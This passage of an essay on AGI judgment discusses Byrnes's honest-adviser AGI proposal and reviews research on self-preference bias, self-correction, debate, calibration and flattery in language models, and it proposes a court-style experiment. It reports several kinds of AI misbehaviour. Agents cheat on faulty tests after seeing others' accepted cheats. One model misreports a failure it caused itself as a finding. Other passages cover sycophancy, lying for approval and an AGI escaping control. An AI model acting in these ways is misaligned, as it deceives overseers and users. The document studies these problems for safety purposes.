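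The AGI could look for evidence in what people do. If families kept slipping back to the river, or if illness and drinking rose in the new town, that would be stronger evidence than any number of thank-you letters. It would be better still to let each household choose. The 5,000 who wanted to go would gain, the rest would stay, and the AGI wouldn't need to know how many people were in each group. This works only if people feel free to refuse, and only for decisions they can make separately, unlike those about climate or laws.

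### An AGI that hates being confused

Byrnes favours what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would enjoy working out what is true and telling people about it. It would be able to read every book and website but not change them, and it would talk to people about its ideas, particularly about how to protect the world from dangerous AIs. It would be an adviser and people would decide what to do, so its mistakes would do harm only if people acted on them.

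Byrnes describes two ways someone might come to take pride in something. Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires think highly of wine. Or he might love drinking it, come to admire others who know about it, and then feel proud that such people would admire him. Byrnes would use the second route for the AGI. Its programmers would make confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful, and he hopes the AGI would then come to take pride in being clear and honest with others. He thinks his own scruples about honesty developed this way.

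The first route seems riskier to him. An AGI that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because the person's immediate reaction depends on how honest it seems. It would then have good reason to lie whenever lying won more approval.

An AGI like the one Byrnes wants would have some protection against flattery, since it would care more about understanding things than about being told it was right. But people who are confidently wrong don't feel confused, and Mill's princes felt sure of nearly everything. A flatterer's neat explanation can also relieve confusion as well as the truth can, and if his facts are all accurate, the AGI may have no reason to keep looking. Its drive to understand seems better suited to puzzles it knows about than to mistakes it doesn't suspect.

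Pride in being correct could even make matters worse. Byrnes himself says that people who think of themselves as knowledgeable dislike discovering that they were wrong, and so avoid arguments that might show it. He advises people to make being wrong less painful and to take pride in looking for reasons their plans might fail. An AGI would probably need pride in finding its own errors more than pride in being right. Disagreeableness has a similar drawback, because an AGI that didn't mind annoying people would resist pressure to agree with them but might also disregard their objections more easily.

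Byrnes says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse. He suspects he likes it partly because the AGI would resemble him. He isn't sure how a dislike of confusion turns into pride in honesty, and his pessimist calls the whole mechanism a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan" that might not survive new technology or huge differences in power. He also worries that the AGI might be wrong or stumped, since disagreeable nerds disagree with each other about plenty of things, or that people might ignore it when it is right. If it were persuasive enough to prevent that, they would also believe it when it was wrong. And if it cared too much about the future, it might escape human control and act for itself.

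The pessimist also sees a dilemma in how long the AGI should go on learning from other sources what counts as good or honest. Suppose something labels its actions as honest or dishonest, and the labels shape its immediate reactions, such as discomfort at giving a misleading answer. If the labels keep updating those reactions, the AGI will eventually reach unfamiliar situations where the labels no longer match what its designers intended, and it will learn the wrong lesson. If the updating stops, its reactions will stay the same while the world and its understanding of the world change, until the reactions no longer mean what they once did. This is why the pessimist doubts that engineers could remove the AGI's need for contact with other people by tuning it.

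If the labels come from people who depend on the AGI, flattery makes the first option worse. They might praise its candour whatever it said, and the praise would teach it that it was already candid enough. An AGI that stopped updating before it became powerful would avoid this problem, but it would have learned what flattery sounds like when people had less reason to flatter it.

People seem to manage a partial compromise. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that recognises other people as people learns only when someone is physically present. At other times it works without learning, so we can care about people we will never meet without unlearning compassion. An AGI's designers might similarly let its reactions update only in response to people who had nothing to gain from pleasing it, but such people would be hard to find once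 it ran most of the world.

Byrnes finds both sides of the dilemma intuitively unacceptable. If he had to choose, he would mostly let the AGI keep updating, as humans do. His proposal postpones some of the difficulty, because an AGI that only talks to people can start work before new technology has transformed the world. But he thinks philosophical reflection alone could still change the AGI's concepts enough to disrupt what it had learned.

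## What do present AI systems show about judgment without outside correction?

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so researchers can't directly study how one might lose its judgment. But language models already grade their own work, review each other's work, and run in teams with little human supervision, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do these things.

### Marking their own work

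Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models' work therefore still needs checking, and people increasingly leave that to a model, sometimes the same one that did the work.

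A model that ranks its own answer highly may be biased, or the answer may be good. To distinguish between these, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without being told which model wrote which. If a model ranks its own answer third and the other seven judges rank it fifth on average, the model has a bias of two places. The answer's quality can't explain the gap, because all eight judges ranked the same text.

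The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models showed it, including some whose answers were among the weakest. This implies that the models placed their own answers at about 3.4 on average. The true places of eight answers must average 4.5, so the models can't all have been right.

A model probably favours its own answers because it judges them by the same standard it used to write them. If that standard gives too much weight to listing rare side effects, the model will list them in its own answers and score those answers higher for it. This would happen even if the model didn't recognise the answers as its own. Vanity doesn't seem to be the reason, because telling the judges who had written each answer made the bias slightly smaller.

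More capable models aren't reliably less biased toward their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions and used two other models to find pairs of answers that were about equally good. They measured how often each model chose its own answer from such a pair, allowing for its general tastes. Greater ability often didn't go with lower bias, and sometimes went with higher bias. Asking models to compare answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. However, the two models used to match the answers agreed with each other only moderately, and a strong model may sometimes have preferred its own answer for a good reason that both missed.

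The bias seems to shrink when a rule settles the matter. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models on instructions that a simple program can check, such as a word limit. Each model wrote a draft that broke an instruction and then had to accept or reject an edit that fixed it. The models showed little or no extra resistance to corrections of their own writing. An AGI's judgment might likewise be more reliable on questions with checkable answers, such as whether a bridge can bear a load, than on what people want.

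### Finding their own mistakes

A model can have the knowledge to correct a mistake and still miss it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) showed models the same errors either in a user's message or in what appeared to be their own answer. On average, models missed 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this failure rate by 89.3%, so the models had the ability to correct these errors but needed something to trigger it.

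That average comes from 14 open models that hadn't been trained to reason at length before answering. The blind spot was smaller, at 41.4%, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, and newer models may do better still. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a fresh session, where the work looks like someone else's. This should help with the blind spot, but the model would still apply the same standards.

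Checking can also make a model's answers worse. *Cross-Context Review* cites evidence that models asked to correct themselves sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. If a model gets 80 answers out of 100 right, and its review fixes 5 of the wrong answers but spoils 6 of the right ones, its score drops to 79. A model that starts with 95 right answers has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

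A recent model made a mistake that more self-checking might not have caught. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra gave the models too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The data were real, but GPT-6 Astra had caused the pattern itself. An AGI would make a similar mistake if it persuaded people of its view and then counted their agreement as evidence.

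Outside checks have helped AI models a great deal where they exist. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Models have improved quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. They did worse on tasks that needed judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

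### Agreement in groups

Instead of checking its own work, a model can debate with others. Whether this helps depends on what the debaters add besides their opinions.

Suppose 60 of 100 agents start with the right answer, and in each round every agent adopts the answer of a randomly chosen colleague. On average, 60 will be right after any number of rounds, but eventually they will all agree, with a 40% chance of agreeing on the wrong answer. A vote at the start would have given the right one. In the model of debate that Choi, Zhu and Li present in *Debate or Vote* (2025), talking also doesn't make agents more accurate on average. In their experiments, simple voting produced most of the gains that others had credited to debate.

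Debate can do more if good arguments persuade better than bad ones. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and the quotations were checked against the text, so the judges had evidence as well as opinions. An AGI with no peers might still learn from two such debaters if neither tried to please it.

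*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how strongly agents can respond to signs of approval, though the study concerns their conduct more than their beliefs. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to cheat on the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what they could see of their teammates' work.

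Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared record marked code as "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

Rejecting cheats from the start didn't stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated, because even a rejected cheat showed how to pass the test. Seeing honest work fail could also lead agents to cheat. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty.

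Warnings from honest agents worked much better before anyone had approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it had been accepted. Additional warnings also reduced cheating. When agents saw one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. If human courts work similarly, a minister's objection is far more effective before the king announces his decision than afterwards.

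But nothing suggests that the agents came to believe the faulty test was right. They had read the rule and broke it, so the results don't show that their judgment was corrupted. Models also differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Do more capable models know when they are wrong?

More capable models make fewer mistakes, but this doesn't make them well calibrated. Suppose a weak model is right 70% of the time and 75% sure of its answers, while a strong one is right 95% of the time and 99% sure. Per 100 answers, the weak model makes 30 mistakes when its confidence implies 25. The strong model is the better adviser, but it makes 5 mistakes when its confidence implies 1.

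Training can make calibration worse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training, but much less closely after the later stage, which included human feedback. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues blame part of the problem on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". On such a test, a model with only a 10% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise its expected score only when its chance of being right was above 75%. Like Axelrod and Page's ruler, the people who set such tests reward confident advice because they penalize wrong answers too lightly.

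Some evidence also suggests that stronger models are worse at catching the mistakes they still make. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found miscalibrated confidence in six leading models, and it cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors. A stronger model can still end up with fewer errors. For example, a weak model that makes 40 mistakes and corrects 30% of them is left with 28, while a strong one that makes 10 and corrects 10% is left with 9. The strong model has already avoided the easy mistakes, so those left are the hardest for it to detect. Outsiders would have trouble detecting them too, as an AGI's human critics would.

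It is unclear whether calibration improves with ability. Comparing models from different companies won't answer this, because they differ in training as well as ability. A better test would compare models of several sizes from one family, all trained the same way, on questions that none of them can easily check.

### Courtiers more than kings

Today's models resemble courtiers more than rulers, since training on users' ratings has taught them to flatter. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems (*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, 2026). Du, Xie and colleagues point out that the flattery goes almost entirely from the AI to the user (*Alignment Without Understanding*, 2025). People have little reason to flatter a system that holds no authority and can't reward them.

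A model that grades other models holds a small amount of power, because developers train new models on the scores it gives. If the judge prefers its own style, the new models will learn to imitate it, much as Prendergast's engineer learned to guess what her boss believed. The judge may then give their work steadily higher scores. Yang's and Ansari's studies make this a reasonable worry, but they measured judges' existing biases and didn't test whether a judge's accuracy fell as other models learned to please it.

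Present models also hold power too briefly to develop the habits of a long-serving ruler. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the influence disappeared when the conversation ended, but a brain-like AGI that never stopped learning might keep it.

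These models also lack Byrnes's social drives, as far as anyone knows, so we can't learn from their mistakes what pride or a wish for admiration would do. But the mistakes do show that a system can favour its own work and overlook its own errors without wanting to be admired.

### An experiment with an artificial court

Researchers could test the effect of power more directly by putting one model in charge of others. This manager model would make 200 decisions in a row, keeping notes on what it learned. The questions would have known answers, but researchers would tell the manager the result of only one decision in twenty. Before each decision, the manager would state its leaning and then receive advice from five other models, some stronger and some weaker, each of which had seen different evidence.

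After every ten decisions, the manager would rate its advisers. In half of these courts, a copy of the highest-rated adviser, with the same notes, would replace the lowest-rated one. In the other half, a lottery would determine which adviser left and which was copied. All advisers would know their court's rule. Managers in both groups would have the same instructions and kinds of questions, so any growing difference in the managers' accuracy should come from the advisers' dependence on the managers.

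Each adviser would also record a private answer before hearing the manager's leaning, which would show where the truth was getting lost. With invented numbers, the share of right answers over the last 50 decisions might look like this:

| | Advisers' private answers | Advisers' reports | Manager's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's ratings decide who stays | 80% | 65% | 60% |
| A lottery decides who stays | 80% | 79% | 74% |

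Here the advisers know just as much in both groups, and the manager loses about five points whichever group it is in, so the damage comes from flattery. If the advisers' private answers got worse in the first group, the manager would be keeping weaker advisers. If their reports stayed accurate and only the manager's decisions got worse, it would be ignoring good advice.

Researchers could also rerun the manager from a copy saved before a bad decision, replacing the advisers' reports with their private answers. The manager would have the same aims and face the same choice, so if it then decided correctly, the false reports caused the original mistake. Historians can only guess what Mao would have done with honest harvest figures.

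Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 independent decisions in each group, and more in practice, because decisions by the same manager tend to be similar. Vaid's study used over 20,000 agents, so an experiment of this size is feasible. In another group, the manager could have a peer, an equally able model that it couldn't dismiss and whose objections it had to answer. If accuracy didn't fall in that group, that would be good evidence for Mill's view that deference is what damages judgment.

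The hardest part would be imitating a ruler's wish for praise. A manager that keeps notes but doesn't otherwise learn can be misled, but flattery can't change what it wants. Researchers could train the manager as it worked, rewarding it when its advisers praised it. That would be closer to Approval Reward, but still crude, because it would reward the manager for even insincere praise. The results would also be harder to interpret, because a manager that began to choose popular decisions over correct ones might have come to believe the popular decisions were correct, or might have stopped caring whether they were. Researchers would therefore need to ask for its private answers too.
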